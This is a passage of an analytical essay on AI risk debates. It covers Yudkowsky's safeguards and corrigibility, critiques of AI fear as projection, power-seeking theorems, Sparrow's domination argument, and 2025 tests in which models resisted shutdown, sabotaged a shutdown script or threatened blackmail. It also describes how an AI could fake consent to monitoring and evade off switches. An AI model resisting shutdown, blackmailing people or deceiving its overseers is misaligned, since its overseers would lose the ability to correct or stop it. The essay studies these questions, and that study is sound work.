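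Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards. He distinguished an "adversarial paranoid" from a "professional paranoid," who considers rationally how things might go wrong. A professional paranoid can explain to a young AI that radiation might flip a bit in its memory and give it goals it would now deplore, and then ask it to help prepare for that.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to agree that safeguards were a good idea because it would have no bias in its own favor. If you asked a Friendly AI to assess another AI much like itself, it would probably say that the other was new and untested and that safeguards looked like a good idea. It should then reach the same verdict about itself. People find it difficult to be this impartial. When John Doe says that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears that she should look out for Sally Smith.

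The AI can then decide whether to accept a safeguard by weighing its expected benefits against its drawbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a future version of the AI has a 5 percent chance of going wrong and doing ten times as much harm as a sound version would do good. A safeguard would prevent that harm but make a sound version 1 percent less useful. On average, it would prevent harm equal to about half the good a sound version would do and sacrifice about 1 percent of that good, so an AI that cares about people should favor it.

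Yudkowsky proposed a "poor man's flight recorder," which would write a readable version of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI could not tamper with. If a later version of the AI decided to hide something, the record would show that intention before the AI could act on it. He thought such safeguards should stop the AI from hiding things even when it believes it has a good reason, because a version that has gone wrong would probably believe it had one.

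But the AI's consent is meaningful only if the AI is already Friendly. An AI with other goals also has a good reason to agree to the flight recorder, since refusing would arouse suspicion, so the programmer would hear the same answer from either AI. The recorder may still catch the one that was pretending, but that is why an adversarial paranoid would have wanted it. The two kinds of paranoid may install much the same equipment and disagree mainly about how much to rely on it.

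### The off switch again

The idea later became a design rule on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. *Non-adversarial principle* states that designers should never put themselves in conflict with the AI they are building. If the AI has an off switch, they should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, not how to post armed guards around it. If they don't think the AI is ready to use the internet, they should try to build one that would do nothing there even if it got access.

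Then they should disconnect it anyway. Engineers put a nuclear reactor inside a concrete shell in case the core melts, but they don't plan for a meltdown and rely on the shell to hold. Containment is the same kind of backup in the Arbital rule. If the AI ever tries to escape, even unsuccessfully, its designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

Arbital supports this with an argument about search. An AI that looks for a way onto the internet is searching through possible plans, and designers who rely on containment are betting that it won't find one that works. They can block every route they think of, including exotic ones, such as an AI varying its memory use to produce a cellphone signal, but a superhuman search may find routes that never occurred to them. Arbital therefore argues that it is safer never to start the search, and compares starting it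 and then obstructing it to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

Nobody knew how to follow the rule, which Arbital calls a "major open problem." The coffee robot illustrates the difficulty. Suppose its designers reward it for being shut down so that it won't resist. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and it succeeds 90 percent of the time if nobody interferes, so staying on is worth 0.9. If a shutdown is worth 0.5, the robot gains by disabling the switch. If a shutdown is worth 1, it gains by getting somebody to press the switch. At exactly 0.9 it has no preference, so it has no motive to resist, but it also has no motive to repair the switch if it breaks.

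Arbital lists other repairs that fail in similar ways. An AI that values having an off switch will still prefer that nobody press it. If it wants people to be able to press the switch whenever they wish, it has a reason to influence their wishes. If it must shut down when they press it, it may first build another machine to finish the job. Designers could try to make an AI that never thinks about the switch, but an AI that is good at learning about the world will tend to discover it. These repairs fail because a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee includes, by default, a search for ways to avoid a shutdown before the coffee arrives.

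This concedes a lot to people with the adversarial attitude. They may be wrong to imagine a resentful machine, but a capable machine with a goal comes into conflict with its operators by default, and its designers have to find a way to prevent that. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected an AI with the right goal to see at once that hiding things from its programmers would work against that goal.

### What Yudkowsky took back

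Yudkowsky had already changed his view of Friendly AI. In 2001 he had treated it as a precaution, something to do "just to be sure," as he recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). At the time, he did not claim to know whether a superintelligence could really devote everything within its reach to making paperclips.

Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen with no mind behind it. The effect gave him a third example, after natural selection and human intelligence, of what he called an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process can aim at any target, and getting better at hitting the target doesn't improve the target. He concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing,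 filling space with general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described his shock on realizing this in late 2002. He had argued carefully for pressing ahead at full speed without knowing everything he needed to know. Those arguments rested on a belief that the arrival of superintelligence could not go wrong, because anything so intelligent would be too smart for that. He compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He also gave up the argument that a careful project should hurry because careless rivals might otherwise win. He now thought that even the best available project could kill everyone.

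Yudkowsky later advised readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. But the two essays extend his claims about instincts rather than withdraw them. He already did not expect AI to have human vices, and he now stopped expecting it to have human decency, which he had half expected to come with intelligence.

Yudkowsky was less worried about the people who would own the machines. Bill Hibbard, a critic of the Singularity Institute's plans, warned that companies and governments would give AIs values that served themselves, and that only a public movement for regulation could stop them. In an email reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) called his own theory "confessedly incomplete" but told Hibbard there was "nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set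 of values could give it fair ones, while anyone who didn't would get an AI that did something they never intended, and would effectively be committing suicide. He found it hard to believe that someone who had mastered such a difficult skill would use it for anything "so small and mean."

That claim expressed faith in clever people, and he gave no evidence for it. Hibbard had also correctly predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organizations, not on researchers' desktops.

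By 2025 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the institute, argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, they still reject the claim that AIs will turn on humanity in revenge for being worked hard without pay. The claim would support their conclusion, but they call it a mistake because it assumes that an intelligent machine has human emotions.

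They also reject the more golem-like picture of an AI that blindly carries on with its task until everyone is dead, never learning that people wanted something else. In their view, a superintelligence would know exactly what people wanted, and the danger is that it wouldn't care. In Yudkowsky's 2001 terms, this machine is more like the djinn, because it understands the wish and has its own aims, and lacks only the malice. He had allowed for such a case then, in a sentence about AIs with unforeseen and inhuman tendencies, but had spent far more time on golems and devils.

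The supplement uses his old argument against some comforting ideas. A superintelligence will want to learn things, but *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* points out that it could learn without enjoying discovery. *Taking the AI's Perspective* discusses the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to give a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it observes. He expected it to value humans because they produce science and art. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could do far better by building machines that turn a simple starting number into complicated data, and then revealing the number. Repeating this would give it an endless supply of simple explanations, so it would have no use for people.

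They also cite an experiment from the 1970s, in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favored groups with slow population growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. None learned to take only as much food as it needed, which is what a person might have hoped for. The experiment is only an analogy for AI, but it shows that a process with no human feelings can meet a reasonable-sounding target in a way nobody would have chosen.

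Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop people from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future, but they deny that they are taking the human side in a tribal quarrel. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about minds that run on transistors and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. Yudkowsky has reversed his position on policy since 2001, when he marked both regulation and relinquishment as negative in a list of policies. His attitude to the machines has changed much less. These positions are consistent, because people can guard against a danger without believing that it is hostile to them.

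### Machines that learn from people

In one respect, Yudkowsky's main premise fits today's language models poorly. He argued in 2001 that complex instincts such as retaliation don't appear in source code unless somebody writes them, but nobody writes a language model's behavior line by line. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by humans, who retaliate, flatter themselves and resent their bosses. A model can therefore continue a quarrel the way people usually do without having an evolved instinct to do so.

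Yudkowsky partly anticipated that an AI might learn to retaliate from human writing. He expected an AI to have read thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote, he added that a "fairly stupid AI" might take the idea from human literature, though it might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. He treated this as a side issue, but something like it is now a serious possibility for the most capable AI systems.

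Training also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about reflexes, which assumed that the AI would decide for itself whether to turn a useful policy into a reflex and would notice what it could lose by doing so. In a language model, training determines this before the model can decide anything, and training, like evolution, cannot foresee the consequences. When people suggested breeding AIs by artificial evolution, Yudkowsky answered that this would reproduce a human trait only if it reproduced the pressures behind that trait. For self-serving beliefs, these included a social life, politics and something like a face that gives away a lie. But a model that learns from text can copy what people with those traits write without ever facing the pressures that produced them.

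Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she would confuse one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse. People often predict an angry friend by feeling a little of the anger themselves, but this works because their brains are similar, and a language model has no such similarity to rely on. They therefore expect something unfamiliar to produce the model's behavior, however human that behavior looks. They expect the same of an AI that learns to express noble sentiments, even though its performance might make them cry.

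The actress analogy gives a good reason not to infer that a model is angry because it sounds angry, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that can send emails and run programs could do real harm by acting out a resentful character, whatever is going on inside it. Companies also train their models after pretraining to behave as one consistent assistant. This is more like hiring the actress to play a single part for years than sending her to study everyone in a bar, and it is harder to be sure that she wouldn't take on some of the character's traits.

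The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, made a different criticism of the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argued that learning from human writing gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models aim at. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept.

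He also considered cases where models had deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Most seemed to do so for reasons a person could follow, such as staying helpful, finishing a task or playing a character. Some might have sought power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, but he found some of the models' written reasoning creepy and alien, and thought it plausible that more powerful systems would remain so.

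Carlsmith's cases pose problems for both sides. They suggest that models have picked up recognizable human aims, good and bad, which is more than one would expect from the actress analogy. But if any model values its own survival for its own sake, it has the trait that Yudkowsky said a designed mind would lack. The cases don't show where such a drive came from. A model could have learned it from stories about people and robots who don't want to die, or from training on tasks that it could finish only by staying switched on.

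Yudkowsky's claim that designed minds lack human drives therefore holds only if nothing has put those drives in, and builders may put them in without meaning to. Intelligence alone is still no reason to expect such drives. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any passion for chess or wish to prove itself.

Yudkowsky's claim that people guard against the wrong failure is now about half right. A model might act out a rebellion it learned from novels, so preparing for one is no longer foolish. A tamper-proof record of the model's reasoning may be useful whatever its motive, but other precautions depend on the motive. Someone who expects a resentful AI may try to prevent trouble by treating it better, but better treatment would do nothing about an AI traffic controller that has never learned what is wrong with running people over.

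In 2001 Yudkowsky also wrote that if an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost." That is plausible for a superintelligence, but not for a system that its operators can still catch, switch off and retrain. Carlsmith places much of his hope in AIs between these two, capable enough to help with safety research but without needing perfect values. He wants them to refuse to go rogue in roughly the way an honest person refuses to steal, whether or not they share humanity's long-term goals. Builders would have to achieve much less for this than for unity of will. Even so, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with alien drives to refuse.

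The change in how people build AI has weakened unity of will more than any other part of Yudkowsky's case. He imagined programmers who would write the AI's goals, explain the reasons for them, and check that it had understood. Companies now can train a model toward the goals they want, but they can't look inside it and read the goals it has. If it says it wants an off switch, it may be sincere, or it may have learned that a well-behaved AI would say so.

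## Whether the fear projects human dominance onto machines

If nobody can read a model's goals, people have to guess at them, and the mind they know best is their own. Several critics think the fear of being ruled by machines comes from this guessing. In their view, people who expect a clever machine to seize power are describing humans, or one kind of human. Psychologists call this projection. Some critics say people project the instincts of male primates, while others say they project the habits of technology companies or an old belief that the clever are born to rule.

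### Primates and elephants

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of the argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argued that this ability doesn't supply the goal. Humans often want to dominate their rivals because natural selection favored ancestors who did. He found it telling that people who predict catastrophe rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines," able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

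Pinker expanded on this in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and carry off cattle. He argued that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. Both sexes are intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggested testosterone.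 They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

Elephants show that intelligent animals can live without dominating one another. But male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate, so they seek dominance when it benefits them. A machine without testosterone might also seek dominance if power helped it reach its goal.

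### Companies and empires

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought technologists had modeled the AI they fear on their own companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries, destroys civilization, and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that every startup would like to grow like that and destroy its competitors. He had found it odd that such a clever AI would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations don't do this either, because the market doesn't reward the people who run them for it.

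Chiang thought the technologists were sincere but had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image." They could equally have imagined a superintelligence that spent all its time proving theorems. In 2021 he told an interviewer that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, according to *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* in The New York Times.

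Chiang's comparison can also support the fear. A corporation has no hormones or instincts, and most of the people in it have a conscience, but it can still do great harm in pursuit of profit. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point about Facebook in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex. He argued that everyone who works at Facebook knows people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to do anything about it. If that is how corporations work, a system can override what people care about without any urge to dominate them. Chiang is more convincing when he says that powerful companies already exist and that governments should regulate them.

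In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) traced the fear to the old idea that the cleverest should rule. He began with Plato, who wanted a philosopher king to rule the ideal state. A generation later, Aristotle argued that people with more reason are natural masters and people with less are natural slaves. Europeans used the same reasoning to justify their colonies. In the First World War, psychologists gave intelligence tests to about 1.75 million American recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless. Cave argued that anyone who grows up with this idea will understandably expect cleverer machines to enslave them.

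Cave also used this history to explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford had observed, the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were those of affluent white men. For centuries such men had justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so if a machine became more intelligent than they were, they would have to give up either their position or their justification for it. People they already dominated might find the prospect less alarming. Cave offered no survey to support this explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

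His history does weaken one common argument for the fear, which is that more intelligent groups have always subjugated less intelligent ones. On Cave's account, the colonial powers used superior technology to conquer people and claimed superior intelligence as an excuse. Their conquests are therefore little evidence of what intelligence does by itself.

### Why the source of a belief doesn't settle it

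*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017) parodies arguments against the possibility of superintelligent AI by giving seven reasons why no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight or volume. Another is that belief in supersized machines comes from evolution rather than evidence. According to this argument, our ancestors had good reason to fear large members of the tribe, who could beat them or steal their mates, and "alpha males" in Silicon Valley have inherited this fear, so "we can safely assume this belief to be false."

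The story about our ancestors might be true, but cranes would still be bigger than people. Likewise, Pinker, Chiang and Cave may be right about why people fear AI, but that wouldn't show that AI is safe. Cave wrote only that the history makes the fear easier to understand.

Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex reply, said he was very reluctant to tell his patients that they were projecting. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, tell her that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest in it.

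Some of Alexander's readers complained, correctly, that he hadn't given any reason to think AI was dangerous. The parody has the same limitation. Everybody has seen a machine larger than a person, which is why the parody works, but nobody has seen a superintelligence.

Where a belief comes from does matter if the believer has no other reason for it. Someone may feel sure that AI will want to rule because it seems obvious that clever beings do. Pinker has given that person a good reason to distrust the feeling, since humans developed it by living among other humans. But if someone has an argument for the belief, critics have to address the argument itself. Lack of fear can have psychological explanations too. LeCun worked for a company that hoped to profit from AI, which might help explain his confidence but doesn't make him wrong.

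### Power as a means to something else

The main argument for the fear doesn't assume that machines would want to dominate. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even an AI with a harmless goal could behave harmfully unless people designed it carefully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain "drives," meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

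In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them. Bostrom thought an AI could have the same kind of reason to stay in operation, even if it placed no value on its own survival.

Bostrom agreed with much of the projection argument. He wrote that an AI could be far less like a human than a space alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, while an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Pinker made nearly the same point when he said that being smart is not the same as wanting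 something. He and Bostrom disagree about what a very capable machine would do while pursuing its goal.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker distinguished machines that set out to enslave people from machines that subjugate them by accident while pursuing some other goal. He called the accident scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire human brains but can't understand a simple request. He argued that understanding what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

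His point about testing has some merit, although a machine that understood it was being tested might behave well until the test was over. His point about understanding conflicts with his own premise. If intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate people, it doesn't make a machine want to do what they meant either, just as a swindler can understand what a customer wants without wanting to provide it.

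Pinker also relied on slow progress. In 2015 he wrote that the sustained economic motivation to build a machine with all the abilities of a human mind would probably never exist, but several of the world's richest companies are now trying to build one. He later used the phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that he still seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. The complaint was a little unfair, since he had responded to the accident scenarios, but he hadn't explained why a machine with an ordinary goal would let people switch it off.

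### The argument on Facebook

LeCun responded to that question in a 2019 Facebook discussion, which began when he posted the *Scientific American* article. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined in, and the discussion is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined giving the coffee robot a button that would switch off the human who might otherwise switch off the robot. He said the robot would press the button, and called this a simple mathematical observation.

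LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world. People there would be smart enough to design a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a terrible objective with no safeguards. He offered several ways to prevent a disaster:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers can include safeguards in its objective and add more when something unforeseen goes wrong.
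- People can attack the machine physically, since it needs space and energy.
- A second machine, built only to defeat the first, will win if it has similar computing power.

A car without brakes would kill people, LeCun said, but nobody would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

Zador thought that killing people to avoid being switched off would usually be a bad plan for a robot, because they might fight back. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural solution. He suggested that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

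They also disagreed about what Facebook's history showed. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that they notice and correct their mistakes. Facebook could correct this mistake because its software had no way to resist, but a more capable system might have one.

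Bostrom had already explained that a machine has a reason to resist having its goal replaced, since it would then be less likely to achieve that goal. He considered this reason even more basic than self-preservation, because software can survive as a copy. LeCun's most practical safeguard was to let people keep correcting the machine's objective, but a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to stop them.

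Bengio raised a similar worry, and LeCun replied that equally powerful AIs could set the objectives. Bengio answered that when researchers train one network to judge another, the judge tends to be biased. Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure would kill all eight billion people on Earth, the remaining 0.1 percent chance amounts to eight million expected deaths. People can agree about the machine's psychology and still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

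### Counting the outcomes

The AI researcher Alexander Turner thought the exchange was confused. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he said the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best way for a machine to reach its goal, when we are unsure what that goal is. Russell had described one goal in one imaginary setting. Turner and his colleagues looked for a more general answer in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy achieves the goal better.

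Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. One leads to a switch that turns it off for good. The other leads to a hall with a library, a workshop and a greenhouse, and the machine can settle in any one of them. Its preferences depend only on which of these four endings it reaches.

The machine could rank the four endings in 24 orders. Being switched off comes first in six of them, and one of the rooms comes first in the other 18. If every order is equally likely, there is a 75 percent chance that the door to the hall is the best choice. With 99 rooms, the chance would be 99 percent. The machine doesn't need a goal of surviving for this to happen, because more of the endings are available to it if it stays on.

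Swapping endings gives the same result. If a ranking puts the off switch first, exchanging the off switch with the library produces a ranking that favors the hall. Exchanging it with the workshop or the greenhouse does too, so every ranking that favors the off switch has three counterparts that favor the hall.

Turner and his colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available. If the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, most goals also make it optimal to head toward larger sets of possible endings. Many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent have these symmetries.

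Seeking more power isn't always optimal, however. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures power roughly by how well an agent can expect to do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In an exception it describes, going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4, while going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. But going north is optimal for just a third of the possible goals, as Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also explains.

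A simple map can produce these numbers. Suppose that three endings can be reached from the north and two from the northeast, and that each ending is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best of three is worth 3/4 on average, and the best of two is worth 2/3. Suppose also that two of the three endings can be reached from the north only by going through the northeast. If one of those two is worth the most, the machine should go straight to the northeast, because going north first would be a detour even though it would give the machine more options.

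The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything that matters and always chooses the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) pointed out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may fall far short of the best policy. They found similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the goal can redirect the agent toward different outcomes. If the machine at the two doors followed its goal only 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked a door at random, it would still choose the hall 65 percent of the time.

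### Random goals and real ones

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubted that such reasoning shows very much about catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow first distinguished finding something useful from pursuing it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine that has to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind.

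Gallow then imagined a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. He proved that in any single choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is because reversing all its desires, so that whatever it wanted most becomes what it wants least, also reverses its preference between the two options. Since both sets of desires are equally likely, neither option has an advantage.

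Even odds are still terrible if one of the options is to take humanity apart for its atoms. Gallow also proved that if Sia has four options, it will choose any given one at least 12.5 percent of the time, however bad that option is for people. His result challenges the idea that reasoning about means makes catastrophe the default outcome, but it doesn't show that a powerful machine with random desires would be safe.

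Gallow did find three biases. Sia will tend to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later. It favors certainty because an option with many possible results mixes things it likes with things it doesn't, so that option will rarely be its favorite. This bias may even make Sia less likely to choose survival, since a strange and disruptive machine could leave more to chance by staying on than by switching itself off. The bias toward preserving desires supports Bostrom and is a problem for LeCun's plan to keep correcting the machine's objective.

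The bias toward having more choices agrees with the example of the two doors. But to rule people, a machine would have to gain its choices by taking theirs away, and the machine that can choose among three rooms doesn't do that. Gallow concluded that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. He also knew of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions a machine might face. Mathematicians can count the goals that favor the hall, but they can't tell from that how often real machines will face a similar choice.

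In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined how much a series of power-seeking theorems, including Turner's, bears on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. As his title suggests, the theorems alone do not show that it will. One would also have to show that real AI systems resemble the agents in the proofs, that they would gain power at people's expense, and that people would fail to stop them.

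The biggest gap is that companies don't choose goals at random. If developers succeed in training a machine to rank "switch off when asked" first, it doesn't matter that most other rankings favor the hall. Training could also make matters worse, because a machine rewarded only for finishing long tasks may learn to avoid interruptions more reliably than one with random goals would. The theorem gives some reason to expect trouble if nobody shapes a machine's goals carefully, but it doesn't show how well developers will shape them.

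### Tests on language models

In 2025, researchers reported that some language models had acted to keep themselves running. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online research summary, lists three examples. xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than 90 percent of the time, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail.

Researchers deliberately set up all of these situations. In the shutdown tests, a model worked through short math problems until a message warned it that the computer would shut down if it asked for another. Some models then tampered with the shutdown program and kept working. In the blackmail test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left it few ways to avoid being replaced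 other than blackmail. We can't infer from a 90 percent rate in a test like this how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

Even so, the tests are a problem for Zador and LeCun's claim that systems which never evolved have no reason to protect themselves. The tests don't show why the models resisted shutdown, however. A model might have resisted in order to finish the math problems, as the coffee robot would in order to deliver its coffee. The instructions might also have left it unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. Clearer instructions made some models much less likely to resist, which would be surprising if those models had a strong drive to survive.

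Or the models may have learned this behavior from human writing, since the blackmail test resembles the plot of a thriller. In that case, people who expected machines to show a human trait would have been right, even if they were only projecting their own.

None of these models tried to rule anyone, and keeping a program running for a few more math problems is far from taking over a country. Researchers could learn more about the motive by giving a model a task that goes better if it lets itself be shut down halfway through. A model that protects itself only to finish its work should accept the shutdown, while one that values its own survival might still resist.

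## Whether a kind superintelligence would still be a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people would have good reason to object to a superintelligence even if it wanted them to flourish and the researchers who built it knew it would never harm them. Minsky had described becoming a machine's pet as the lucky outcome, but Sparrow considers it a bad one even if the owner is kind.

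Some people like the idea of being ruled by a kind superintelligence. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time." Wozniak was talking about how well machines would treat people, whereas Sparrow, drawing on an old theory of freedom, objects to the power the machines would have.

### The indulgent employer

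Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. A Roman slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. An easygoing master might let a slave do almost anything, but the slave still wasn't free. Republican theorists use "domination" to mean being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if nobody ever uses that power.

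The philosopher Philip Pettit is the theory's best-known modern defender. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. On the more familiar view of freedom, the worker is free to speak because nobody interferes. Pettit disagrees, because the worker can speak only as long as the employer is willing.

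Pettit uses "interference" to mean removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone who can interfere more or less at will dominates the person's choice. They dominate the person if their power extends to the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with.

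Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people are secure enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power. Their protection doesn't have to be absolute. Social disapproval, for example, is sometimes enough to restrain the rich. But someone who discovers years later that another person had unchecked power over them was still unfree at the time, so a superintelligence could dominate people who didn't know it existed.

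### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. People are free only if nobody can interfere at will in their basic choices.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in those choices at will, because people couldn't stop it.
3. Its kindness would affect how it used this power, but it would still have the power.
4. People would therefore be unfree, like the pets of kind owners.
5. People should want to be free, so they should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist, and they should reconsider research that might create one.

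Sparrow considered several ways to avoid the third step. The AI might interfere only when this was good for people, but he argued that a dictator who does that is still a dictator. The AI might also ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer. Sparrow replied that governments should do this too, but that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. He doubted that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

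The builders might instead make the AI incapable of wanting to act against people. Sparrow doubted they could, and wondered whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Luck pointed out that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks self-restraint reduces domination only if it disables the person exercising it, as a deep-seated neurosis does. A machine that could not even consider interfering might meet this condition, but one that considered it and always decided against it would not. Yudkowsky's ideal AI, which would share people's goals but could correct its makers' moral mistakes, would probably fail too, because it would have to be able to overrule them.

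Critics complain that this makes domination far too common. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbors, and a nurse could throw a patient down the stairs. Pettit accepts that even loving parents would dominate their children if there were no laws. One reply to the critics is to count only what people can do without risking punishment. The nurse then has much less power, because attacking a patient could lead to prison. But a superintelligence that nobody could stop would have no such reason to hold back.

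It is harder to say what people would lose if the machine's kindness were completely reliable. If the chance of it turning on them were one in a million each year, the chance over a century would be about one in 10,000. That would greatly reassure someone who fears harm, but Sparrow's objection would be just as strong if the chance were zero. An indulgent employer is a problem partly because the indulgence may run out, so workers watch what they say. Nobody would need to flatter a perfectly reliable machine or worry about its moods, but people would still be living as they liked only because the machine allowed it. Butler's letter suggests that some people would find this unbearable, while Wozniak apparently wouldn't mind.

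Some philosophers would describe the loss differently from Sparrow. Pettit's paper is partly a response to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic complaint is about being someone's inferior. As Pettit explains this view, a more powerful person is a superior only if they use or endorse their power, or the weaker person submits to it. Kolodny also holds that only human beings can stand in this relation, so on his account a superintelligence could not make people its inferiors in his sense. He accepts, though, that domination may be objectionable too.

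### The same argument about God

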